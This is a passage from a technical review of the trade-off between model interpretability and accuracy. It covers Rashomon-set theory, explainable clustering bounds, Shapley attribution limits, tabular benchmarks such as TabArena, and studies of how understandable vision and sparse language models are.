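2. Higher variance makes overfitting worse. Their bound on how far a good model's true error can exceed its training error includes the term √((2σ²/n) × ln(|R|/ε)), where σ² is the largest loss variance among the good models and |R| is the number of good models. If nothing else changes, the rise from 0.09 to 0.19 increases this term by 46%.
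3. An analyst who sees the overfitting on held-out data switches to a simpler class. In simulations with CART, the best tree depth fell as the researchers added noise.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good, so an even simpler good model is likely to exist.

They tested the last step on 19 data sets and found that the ratio fell as the classes became more complex. They also proved this step for complete decision trees with yes-or-no inputs. The proof assumes that every leaf of every good tree is right by a clear margin and that enough inputs are too weak to produce a good tree by themselves. For ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights, they proved directly that adding noise to the inputs raises the ratio.

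The ratio compares each model only with the best in its own class, so a high ratio doesn't make a class accurate. For example, a class whose only model predicts that everybody will repay has a ratio of 1. The evidence that the simpler class predicts well comes from the held-out data in step 3. Sample size also matters, because with a hundred times as many records, the overfitting term falls to about a tenth. An analyst with noisy outcomes but plenty of data may therefore have no reason to simplify. Semenova and colleagues say that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. Their classification results are based on counting errors, and they warn that under some other losses a single outlier could determine which models are good.

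The argument is weakest when the data has no noise. If the labels come without error from a complicated function, the Rashomon set can be tiny. Image recognition is closer to this case, because the object in a photograph, such as a chair, determines the correct label. Rudin accepts that enormous neural networks dominate in vision and language. Some noiseless problems are still easy, such as reading the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, which almost any method can do because images of different digits differ enough from one another.

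Rudin and colleagues argue that even in vision, specially designed networks can be interpretable without losing accuracy, for instance by comparing a new image with past cases. The Rashomon theorems do not guarantee this for images. Rudin and colleagues also concede that very small models nearly always lose some accuracy, and deny only that interpretability in general requires such a loss. This general claim is hard to refute because they let each field decide what counts as interpretable.

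A good simple model must also stay good when the data change. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that this holds for small changes, if losses lie between 0 and 1. A model whose loss is within ε/2 of the best on the old data is within ε of the best on the new data, provided that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most ε²/8. For ε = 4 percentage points, this limit is 0.0002, roughly the divergence when the share of "yes" answers to one question moves from 50% to 51%. The guarantee therefore wouldn't cover a recession or a new group of borrowers.

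### Restricting the choice of models

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a rule that permits some models in a class and forbids the rest, without specifying the rule. Any such rule involves the same trade-off as the Lasso: it may forbid the best model, but it also leaves fewer models that might fit the training data by luck. Which effect is larger depends on the data, so there can be no general law about whether requiring interpretability reduces accuracy.

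A simple and accurate model may exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with the form "A or B or C", where A, B and C are each a list of conditions that must all hold. Even if a perfect rule of this form exists, no algorithm can reliably find a good one in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs) unless the problem classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

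The task becomes feasible if the algorithm can write its answer as a long list of three-part conditions, all of which must hold. With 30 inputs there are 60³ = 216,000 possible conditions, and the resulting list may be unreadable. A developer could therefore end up with an opaque model even though a readable one would have predicted just as well. This is a worst case, and the 8.1-second search on the FICO data shows that real problems can be much easier.

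### The price of a readable clustering

Some of the most exact results on how much worse a model gets when it is kept simple are about clustering. A supermarket might want to sort its customers into k groups without knowing the right groups in advance. K-medians chooses k centres to minimise the total distance from each customer to the nearest centre, where distance is the sum of the differences on every input. K-means minimises the total squared straight-line distance instead. Either method may use all the inputs at once, so it can be hard to say why a customer belongs to a group.

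Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, studied how much the clustering cost rises when a decision tree with k leaves must define the groups by comparing one input with a threshold at each split. The worst-case ratio of the tree's cost to the cost of the best unrestricted clustering is called the price of explainability. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, later nearly determined this ratio.

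| | k-medians | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 2020 | At most 2 | At most 4 |
| k groups, 2020 | At most a multiple of k | At most a multiple of k² |
| k groups, 2023 | At most 1 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k−1)) | At most a multiple of k ln ln k |
| Unavoidable for some data | About ln k | A multiple of k |

For k-medians, the 2023 formula gives 2 for two groups, 3.8 for ten and 6.2 for a hundred. An algorithm that chooses its threshold questions at random can achieve these values on average. It starts from the centres of an unrestricted clustering and keeps drawing thresholds that separate some of them until each leaf has one centre.

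Suppose a customer's nearest centre differs from them by 1 on one input, and the only other centre differs by 99 on another input. A random threshold separates the customer from the nearest centre with probability 1/100. The expected distance is therefore 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 99 = 1.98, almost twice the original distance of 1.

These are worst-case results, and Gupta and colleagues note that practical data often have good tree-based clusterings. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a tree within a factor of about (ln k)/2 of the best one. The bounds concern distances to cluster centres, so they don't translate into percentage points of predictive accuracy.

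A tree with few leaves can also be tedious to follow. Dasgupta and colleagues describe k points with k − 1 inputs each. One point has zeros on every input, and each of the others has a 1 on a different input and zeros elsewhere. Separating them takes a chain of k − 1 questions, so with 20 groups, placing one customer can take 19 questions.

### Copying a model that already exists

One way to explain an opaque model is to fit a small decision tree to its predictions. The noise argument doesn't apply here, because the predictions come from a fixed function without noise. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between the tree's simplicity and its faithfulness to the model, even on problems where a simple model trained on the original data would do well.

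Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, worked out which trade-offs are possible. They fix a yes-or-no classifier and a set of simple questions, and ask how deep a tree of those questions must be to copy the classifier. The set of questions must have a finite VC dimension, a standard limit on how flexible it can be. There are then only three possibilities, which they illustrate with a classifier that says whether a point lies inside a disc:

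- If the tree can ask only about the point's horizontal position, it can't copy the disc closely for all data.
- If it can ask which side of any straight line the point is on, it can get as close as anyone likes. But the more the data crowd around the edge, the deeper the tree must be, and no limit on depth works for all data.
- If no data fall in a thin ring just outside the disc, one fixed depth is enough for any data and any accuracy, because a polygon fits inside the ring.

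An eight-sided polygon is enough when the ring's width is one-tenth of the disc's radius, but the polygon needs 23 sides when the width is one-hundredth of the radius.

Surprisingly, there is no case between the second and the third. If the tree depth needed has a limit that depends only on the desired accuracy, then a single limit works for every level of accuracy. But that limit could be a million, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular neural network has a readable copy. It also doesn't provide a practical way to find the tree.

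*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (July 2026) proves a theorem that avoids copying by choosing the model and its explanation together. Only models built from explanations are considered, and m of them are drawn at random. If the Rashomon ratio of this class is at least 1 − ε^(1/m), then with probability at least 1 − ε the draw includes a near-optimal model, and so a faithful and useful explanation. With 100 draws and ε = 1%, the ratio must be at least 4.5%. Like the 2019 random-sample theorem it adapts, this result is useful only if someone already knows that good models are common in the class. It also does not help with an opaque model that a bank already uses.

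### The cost of answering "why"

Instead of copying a whole model, a person may ask about one prediction. Suppose a lender approves a loan if income is high and the applicant has either a clean record or a guarantor. An applicant with a high income, a clean record and no guarantor gets the loan. Three questions about this decision have exact answers:

- How few inputs would have to change to reverse it? One, since a low income would be enough.
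- What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it, whatever the others are? High income and a clean record.
- If only the high income is fixed, how many of the possible applicants get the loan? Three out of four.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet, Pérez and Subercaseaux, 2020) studies how hard such questions are to answer for different kinds of model. In the table, "fast" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and "hard" means that none exists unless P = NP.

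| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Smallest set that guarantees it | Hard | Fast | Hard |
| Number of cases with the same decision | Fast | Hard | Hard |

Every question in the table is hard to answer for neural networks, which gives a precise meaning to the common view that they are less interpretable. Even checking whether a given set of inputs guarantees the decision is hard for a network, though it is fast for a tree or a linear classifier. Trees and linear classifiers can't be ranked against each other, because one question is easy for trees but hard for linear classifiers, and another is the reverse. This fits Lipton's view that interpretability isn't a single property.

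The results describe how the computation needed to answer the three questions grows in the worst case as models get larger. A computer may still answer them quickly for a particular network, and a person may struggle with a tree that a computer can analyze easily.

### Different models with the same attribution

Feature attributions usually take less computation to estimate, but they can leave the most useful questions unanswered. For example, a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1, might output 1 only if both inputs are 1. Shapley values explain its output at (1, 1) against a baseline of (0, 0) by changing the inputs one at a time and averaging each input's effect over the two possible orders. The first change leaves the output at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so whichever input changes second gets all the credit. Each input therefore has a Shapley value of 0.5.

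The second model adds half of each input. Each input contributes 0.5 in either order, so the attribution is again 0.5 and 0.5. A third model, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, also gives 0.5 and 0.5, because whichever input comes first gets all the credit.

| Model | Output at (1, 1) | Shapley values | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs are 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Half of each input, added | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
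| At least one input is 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

If the second input is a clean payment record, losing it could take away all of the score, half of it or none of it, and someone who saw only the attribution couldn't tell which.

The problem exists even with one input. Suppose a model's score is 0 at a baseline income and 0.5 at the applicant's income. The attribution for income is 0.5, since it must account for the whole difference. But the score might rise steadily between the two incomes, or it might peak at 0.8 and be falling at the applicant's income. A small increase in income would raise the score in the first case and lower it in the second.

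Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim turned this kind of example into general theorems in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). The theorems cover methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and linear, meaning that the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks. If we know only that the model comes from a reasonably rich class, such attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how it behaves near the case being explained. For example, suppose a test uses attributions to decide whether raising an input slightly would raise the output. If the test is guaranteed to detect at least 90% of real increases, then for some models it also reports an increase at least 90% of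 the time when there is none.

The theorems concern what attributions can guarantee when we know nothing else about the model. If we know that a model is linear, we can calculate its weights from its attributions and the distances from the baseline, and so predict how it responds to any change. The theorems don't cover LIME, because its scores don't have to add up to the difference in output from a baseline, but that doesn't make it reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then running the model on altered inputs. Running each of the three models in the table once, with the second input set to 0, is enough to tell them apart.

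## Benchmark comparisons of interpretable and opaque models on tables of data

The theorems suggest when a simple and accurate model should exist, but they rarely give the accuracy of the best readable model on a particular data set. Benchmarks that compare readable and opaque models measure this directly. Most use tables in which each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column is an input. The most accurate readable model is often an explainable boosting machine (EBM).

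### Fitting and reading an explainable boosting machine

An EBM is a GAM, so its score for a case is a sum:

score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + a few terms of the form f(xⱼ, xₖ)

Traditional GAMs often build their curves from splines, which are smooth pieces joined end to end. EBMs use small decision trees instead. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls the method cyclic boosting, because the algorithm visits the inputs in turn.

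Suppose an EBM is learning to predict house prices. It starts by predicting the average, say $400,000, for every house. The first tree may ask only about floor area. Houses over 150 square metres turn out to have sold for $100,000 more than predicted, and the rest for $60,000 less. The algorithm adds only a small part of these corrections, say a tenth. The next tree may ask only about the age of the house, and it corrects part of the error that remains. After the last input, the algorithm returns to floor area and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times. If a later tree splits at 200 square metres, the two floor-area trees add up like this:

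| Floor area | First tree | Later tree | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 150 m² | −$6,000 | −$1,000 | −$7,000 |
| 150 to 200 m² | +$10,000 | −$1,000 | +$9,000 |
| Over 200 m² | +$10,000 | +$4,000 | +$14,000 |

Trees that each depend on floor area alone merge into a single stepped curve, however many there are. The lender's 400 boosted trees don't, because each mixes several inputs. Fitting in small steps matters when two inputs overlap, such as floor area and number of rooms. If the algorithm fitted floor area completely before number of rooms, it would attribute everything the two have in common to floor area.

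After fitting a curve for each input, the software looks for the pairs of inputs whose joint effect would most reduce the remaining error, and adds terms for a few of them. Each pair term is a grid of numbers that can be shown as a heat map. With 30 inputs and 10 pairs, a reader has 40 plots to study, and can check any prediction by looking up 40 numbers and adding them to the baseline.

These plots describe the model exactly but may still misrepresent the world. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that different algorithms can produce equally accurate GAMs that contradict one another. GAMs that used only a few inputs could miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly, probably because an input that matters for only a few people hardly changes the average loss. Chang and colleagues judged tree-based GAMs, such as EBMs, the most trustworthy.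 *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) adds that equally accurate GAMs can look very different when plotted, and examines which one would best suit a given user.

### The pneumonia model and the limits of a test score

The standard example of an error that people can catch by reading a model comes from a 1990s pneumonia model, which treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. Patients with asthma had survived because they received intensive care, and a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent such patients home.

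Rich Caruana, one of the developers of the EBM, and colleagues returned to the problem with newer models. According to *A hybrid machine learning framework for analyzing human decision making* (2019), they applied GAMs with pair terms to pneumonia risk and 30-day readmission, and argued for interpretable models wherever mistakes are critical. In a GAM, asthma has its own term, so a doctor can see that it lowers the predicted risk, and a developer can set the term to zero. Deleting the asthma column and refitting might not work as well, because related inputs, such as a prescription for an inhaler, could take over part of its effect.

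The case also shows a weakness of benchmarks, which measure how well a model predicts outcomes under past practice. The held-out patients with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so the dangerous rule improves the model's test score. Correcting the rule would probably lower the score, even though the corrected model would be better for deciding on care.

### Comparisons that found small gaps

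*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by Hand, from more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often reached over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of tabular data sets. The paper recommends starting with linear models and small trees, then moving on to GAMs, and measuring how much each increase in complexity improves performance.

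Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared modern GAMs in more detail. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes their results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though from a narrow selection of data sets. Two kinds of GAM, the EBM and one that learns its curves with small neural networks, offered the best combinations of accuracy and readability.

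*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is a much larger study, covering 137 data sets with a numerical outcome and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. It compares twelve methods, but counts them as sixteen because four handle both kinds of outcome. The researchers left out artificial data sets, since many of these come from exact physical equations and would favour methods that search for formulas. They tuned each method and tested it on four splits of the data, which took more than 700,000 training runs.

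For numerical outcomes, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, performed best fairly consistently. For yes-or-no outcomes, the methods had no stable ranking, and measurable properties of a data set, such as its size or how nearly linear it is, didn't help predict which method would perform best. Methods that search for especially compact models also took much longer to train. These results help a developer who has already decided to use an interpretable model. But the study compares interpretable models only with one another, so it can't show how much accuracy a developer loses by choosing one over an opaque model.

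In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared interpretable and opaque models on two public policy problems. In the first, a school wants to predict which students will fail, and it can offer tutoring to up to a quarter of its students. In the second, a county wants to find houses worth at least $645,000, and its tax assessors can inspect up to a quarter of all houses. The school data had 1,044 records and the housing data 21,613. Besides overall accuracy, they measured precision in the top quarter, the share of cases a model flagged there that were truly positive.

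| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest (opaque) | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |
| Baseline that ignores the inputs | 77% | 20% | 75% | 20% |

The best readable model was about one point less accurate overall than the best opaque one in both problems. The opaque model improved on the baseline by 12 points for students and 14 for houses, and the readable model achieved 11 and 13 of those points, in line with Hand's 90%. The two kinds of model tied on precision for students, but boosted trees led by seven points for houses, so assessors would find 85 expensive houses in every 100 flagged instead of 78. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because it gives equal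 weight to the many cheap houses that no assessor would visit.

Both data sets have complications. The school data counted absences and past failures over all three years, including the year the models were supposed to predict. This made the task easier for every model and may have narrowed the gap between them. For the housing data, Bell and colleagues removed postal codes, partly because they correlate with race. They also didn't test a GAM, so their only interpretable models were linear models and a decision tree.

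### What people understood about these models

Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the readable models better. For the school problem, they recruited 168 people who worked in education, and for the housing problem, 168 from the property business. Each participant worked with one opaque system, a random forest with or without SHAP diagrams, and one readable system, either a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram. Everyone also saw which inputs mattered most to the model overall.

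Participants predicted the model's output for one student or house, then named the model's most important input. Neither task showed a statistically significant difference between the opaque models as a group and the readable models as a group. Participants rated the readable models as more confusing. In the school problem, those who saw the random forest without SHAP were the best at predicting its output. People who saw a decision tree often named the input at the top of the diagram as the most important, whether or not it was.

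This is good evidence that a formula or a tree diagram doesn't automatically help people who spend about ten minutes with it. It is weaker evidence about whether opaque models are understandable. Someone who knows nothing about a model might still guess that it predicts a student with many past failures will fail again. Common sense would give the wrong answer in the pneumonia case, because most people would expect asthma to raise the predicted risk. The study didn't test whether participants could find a counterintuitive rule like that one. The second task was also unclear, as Bell and colleagues acknowledge, because participants saw the details of one person or house but had to say what affected the model's predictions in general.

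### TabArena and the rise of tabular foundation models

Older comparisons can make a gap look small because they leave out the best opaque models or use badly tuned ones. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating, to fix this. They reviewed 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51, dropping duplicates, tables made from images, data sets without a real prediction task, and those for which a random split would be inappropriate. For most methods, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, and also combined the predictions of several versions (ensembling).

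TabArena compares methods with Elo ratings, a system from chess. On each data set, the method with the lower error beats the other. The ratings are chosen to fit these results, so that the expected share of data sets on which method A beats method B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A model rated 400 points above another is expected to beat it ten times for every loss. A random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1000, which sets the scale.

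Elo ignores the size of a win, so TabArena also reports improvability, the percentage by which a method's error would fall if it matched the best method on that data set:

(method's error − best error) / method's error × 100%

TabArena averages improvability over the data sets, and lower is better. In June 2025, the tuned and ensembled EBM had a rating of 1292 and an improvability of 14.4%. The highest-rated single method, a neural network called RealMLP, had a rating of 1569 and an improvability of 6.4%. The 277-point difference in rating implies that RealMLP would beat the EBM on 83% of data sets.

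The EBM still did better than a tuned and ensembled random forest, which had 1201 points, although Breiman thought that readable models could not match random forests. Newer opaque models did better than both.

(Ensembling makes the EBM a little harder to read, since each version can bring its own pair terms. Without it, the tuned EBM had 1236 points and an improvability of 15.0%, so the comparison doesn't depend much on this.)

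The opaque models that now lead are tabular foundation models. Developers train such a network once, usually on artificial tables, and then apply it to new tables without further training. The network reads a table's labelled records together with a new case and outputs a prediction. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one with about 29 million parameters. Its training schedule implies about 35 million tables, all generated from random networks of causes and effects. Such a model is opaque in an unusual way because its parameters hold a general procedure for learning from tables and were fixed before it received any of the lender's records. The lender's 400 trees, by contrast, at least contain questions about late payments.

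Cheng and colleagues reproduce the TabArena leaderboard as it stood in October 2026, with 99 entries on the same 51 data sets. Tabular foundation models held the first ten places. The methods below are tuned and ensembled, except for the random forest and Kumo-Tabular, which run with their default settings.

| Method | Elo, June 2025 | Improvability, June 2025 | Elo, October 2026 | Improvability, October 2026 |
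|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | | | 1957 | 4.4% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% | 1476 | 15.1% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3% | 1411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% | 1254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9% | 1173 | 22.7% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1000 | 21.0% | 1000 | 28.0% |

Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model, had the highest rating. The EBM ranked 58th, 703 points lower, which implies that Kumo-Tabular would beat it on 98% of data sets, or about 50 of the 51. Given the error ranges of the ratings, that figure could be as low as 96%. Another foundation model, LimiX-2, had the lowest improvability, at 3.3%.

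Ratings from the two dates aren't directly comparable, because an Elo rating depends on which other methods are in the pool. RealMLP lost 93 points between the two leaderboards, but that doesn't mean its predictions got worse. Its expected share of wins over the EBM also fell, from 83% to 78%, although the data sets were the same. Improvability depends on the pool too. The default random forest's improvability rose from 21% to 28% because the best result on each data set had improved. With more entries, some of that improvement will be luck, since each method is compared with whichever one happened to do best on the test.

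It is safer to compare the EBM with the leading model at each date. On a data set where both models had their average improvability, the EBM's error would have been about 9% higher than RealMLP's in June 2025 and about 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's in October 2026. The gap therefore widened, and on ordinary tables the observation that the most accurate models are opaque is now better supported than it was in 2025.

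That holds for random splits, which may favor the foundation models. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the maker of a leading foundation model, says that earlier foundation models fell behind well-tuned conventional models when the test cases came from a later period or a new group, such as a different hospital. Prior Labs' new model narrowed these gaps, but tuned conventional neural networks still did best on such data and on very large tables. These results come from BeyondArena, a benchmark for harder kinds of tables. The copy of the results that Cheng and colleagues print has 41 entries, none of them an EBM. The main readable entries are linear models, which are near the bottom. It is therefore still unclear how EBMs compare when the hospital or the year changes.

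### How much accuracy is at stake

A method can lose on nearly every data set and still be only slightly worse, so a poor average rank doesn't always mean a poor improvability. In October 2026, the EBM's average rank among the 99 entries was worse on tables with numerical outcomes (65th) than on the others (52nd), but its improvability was better (16% against 22%). This means the EBM lost more often on the numerical tables, but by a smaller percentage.

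Percentages of error can also exaggerate small differences between models. For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena defines error as 1 minus the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. If the best method has an AUC of 0.99 and another has 0.98, the second has an improvability of 50%. The same difference of 0.01 gives an improvability of only 4% if the AUCs are 0.75 and 0.74.

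Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, provide a comparison in plain AUC. They tuned four kinds of opaque model, including random forests and neural networks, and tested them on 20 random splits of each data set. The opaque models had an average AUC of 0.917. A GAM built from splines had 0.900, and a linear model 0.883. Three calculations from the first two numbers give quite different impressions:

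| Description of the gap | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in AUC | 0.917 − 0.900 | 0.017 |
| Share of the gain over guessing that the GAM keeps | 0.400 / 0.417 | 96% |
| Share of the GAM's error that the opaque models avoid | 0.017 / 0.100 | 17% |

All three numbers are correct, but people who see little trade-off tend to use ones like the first two, while people who run leaderboards tend to use ones like the third. The 0.917 is an average over four kinds of model, so the best one for each data set would probably do better. None of the four was a tabular foundation model. The GAM had no pair terms and wasn't an EBM, so interpretable models could probably do better too.

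Whether such a gap matters depends on what people do with the predictions. If the county only wants to plan its inspections, being right about seven more houses in every 100 flagged could justify a more complex model. In the pneumonia case, a hospital should accept a larger loss of measured accuracy, because some of that accuracy comes from a rule that could kill patients. TabArena's average can't settle either case, because its tables range from credit records to measurements of concrete and aircraft noise. By the previous section's argument about noisy data, the gap should be smaller for credit records than for the physical measurements.

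### Using opaque models to build better GAMs

A developer can also fit a GAM to an opaque model's predictions instead of the real outcomes, which is called distillation. The GAM then summarises the opaque model, and Selbæk and Hammer worked out what such a summary can contain. They start from partial dependence curves. A developer draws the curve for floor area by setting every house's floor area to 100 square metres, averaging the model's predictions, and repeating this for other areas. If the inputs are independent of one another, adding up these curves gives the best possible summary with one curve per input. Whatever it misses is due to interactions. For the staircase light, the average output is one half for each position of either switch, so both curves are flat and the summary doesn't show that the switches affect the light.

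Real inputs are rarely independent, so Selbæk and Hammer also tested several kinds of explanation on 13 real data sets. They turned SHAP values into one average curve per input and added the curves together to make predictions. These predictions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the opaque models' outputs. Their AUC on the real outcomes was 0.895, compared with 0.900 for the GAM and 0.917 for the opaque models.

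This weakens the case for fitting an opaque model and then explaining it with curves. The opaque model's advantage comes mostly from its interactions, which the curves leave out. A lender who did this would make more accurate decisions, but applicants would get an explanation that predicts repayment no better than a GAM and doesn't fully match the model used to refuse them. The result applies to averaged curves. A single applicant's SHAP values still add up exactly to that applicant's score, though they have the problems described in the previous section.

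Jia and colleagues instead use the opaque model to choose which interactions a GAM should include. Their method, TabDistill, applies a tabular foundation model to the data and hides different combinations of inputs to see which inputs jointly affect its predictions. It repeats this for each record, counts how often it finds each interaction, and gives the most frequent ones to an EBM. The EBM then learns from the real outcomes, so a mistake by the foundation model can add a useless term but cannot make the explanation unfaithful.

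They tested TabDistill on 79 small data sets against the EBM's standard way of choosing pairs, a method that extracts rules from a random forest, and six variants of TabDistill. With one to eight interactions allowed, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5 among the nine methods on numerical outcomes, against 4.6 for the standard method. On non-numerical outcomes, the ranks were 3.1 and 3.8. In a separate comparison of six models on numerical outcomes, an EBM with four interactions chosen by TabDistill had an average rank of 2.3, better than boosted trees (3.3) but worse than the foundation model itself (1.6).

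Ranks don't show how much the errors fell, so it is hard to say how much of the gap on TabArena this approach could close. The data sets also had fewer than ten inputs each. Nine inputs form only 36 pairs and 84 triples, so a developer could almost try them all. Guidance on which to try would be more valuable with 30 inputs, which form thousands of pairs and triples. TabDistill can also select triples, which an EBM can use, but they are hard to draw.

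## Measurements of how understandable neural networks are inside

For images and text, no model as readable as an EBM can compete with a large neural network, so a benchmark like TabArena can't measure how much accuracy developers would lose by choosing a readable model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, have instead tested how well people understand the parts of finished networks, to find out whether better networks are harder to read. They have also trained networks to be readable and recorded how much worse their predictions became.

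### What people understand about vision networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine image classifiers to see whether larger networks are easier to understand. They could be, because a network with more neurons has less need to store several concepts on each one. The classifiers ranged from GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

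Participants saw nine images that strongly activated one unit of a network and nine that activated it weakly. They then picked which of two new photographs activated it strongly, so guessing would score 50%. When the examples were real photographs, people scored about 80% for each of the nine networks. The networks' own accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no clear relationship with these scores. When the examples were artificial images generated to activate the unit, people did worse, and their scores fell somewhat as the networks' accuracy rose.

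The 80% score overstates how well people understood the units, because the two photographs were among those in the collection that activated a unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks and used slightly less extreme photographs, the scores dropped sharply.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another flaw. They replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, probably by using the weakly activating images to rule out an answer. In the 2023 study, people had scored 83% for the first network and 80% for the second. Measured from the new baselines instead of 50%, the second network is three to four points ahead of the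 first.

The researchers' own experiment covered six vision transformers, a type of network that splits an image into patches. Because single neurons often have several meanings, they first trained a sparse autoencoder on each network. This second network rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands, with each feature intended to stand for one concept. Participants studied examples of a feature, then either clicked where they expected it in a new image or described it in words, so they could not find the answer by ruling out a wrong one. The analysis included 377 participants.

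| Network | Learned from | Locating features (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small) | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
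| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are foundation models for images, and all were harder to understand than ViT-B, which is about the same size. But the networks' scores did not correlate with their performance on any benchmark that Colin and colleagues examined. With only six networks, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

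Networks were easier to understand when their features responded to small areas of an image. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages such features, and people located them much better than DINOv2's. A network can also seem easier to understand than it is. People were most confident about DINOv2, although they were worst at locating its features.

Automated measures also give no sign of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), vision transformers usually scored lower for interpretability, but among convolutional networks, an older design, the larger and more accurate ones tended to have clearer parts. On this evidence, how interpretable a vision network is depends more on how developers build and train it than on how accurate it is.

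### Training a language model with few connections

Nobody trained those networks to be readable, so comparing them can't show what a network would lose by being readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by training small language models at OpenAI with nearly all of their connections removed. The models learned from Python code to predict the next token, which is a word, a symbol or a piece of one.

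At each training step, the algorithm does two things:

1. It adjusts the weights in the usual way to lower the loss.
2. In every table of weights, it keeps those furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero.

The algorithm gradually reduces the share of weights it keeps over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can come back if a later adjustment makes it large enough.

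Layers in a transformer pass information forward through a shared set of numbers called channels. Most of the models had 2,048 channels. A neuron in an ordinary model can read from all of its model's channels, while a neuron in the sparsest models reads from only a handful. This sparsity makes it hard for a model to spread a concept over many channels.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small coding tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds text or a set. Others require it to close a nested list with the right number of brackets, or to predict from a file's name whether the program will read the file or write to it.

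For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it, which they call a circuit. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons and the points where layers read from or write to channels, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. The search gives each node an on-off switch and looks for the settings that minimise

task loss + c × number of nodes left on

where c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. A node that is off stays fixed at its average value over the training text, so it can't carry any information about the current program. The circuit usually had to reach a loss of 0.15, which is what a model would get by always giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

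The model could still do the task when everything outside the circuit was switched off, but it did much worse when only the circuit was switched off.

A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model that predicted Python about equally well. The dense model's larger circuits therefore weren't necessary for that level of accuracy.

### How the model closes a quotation

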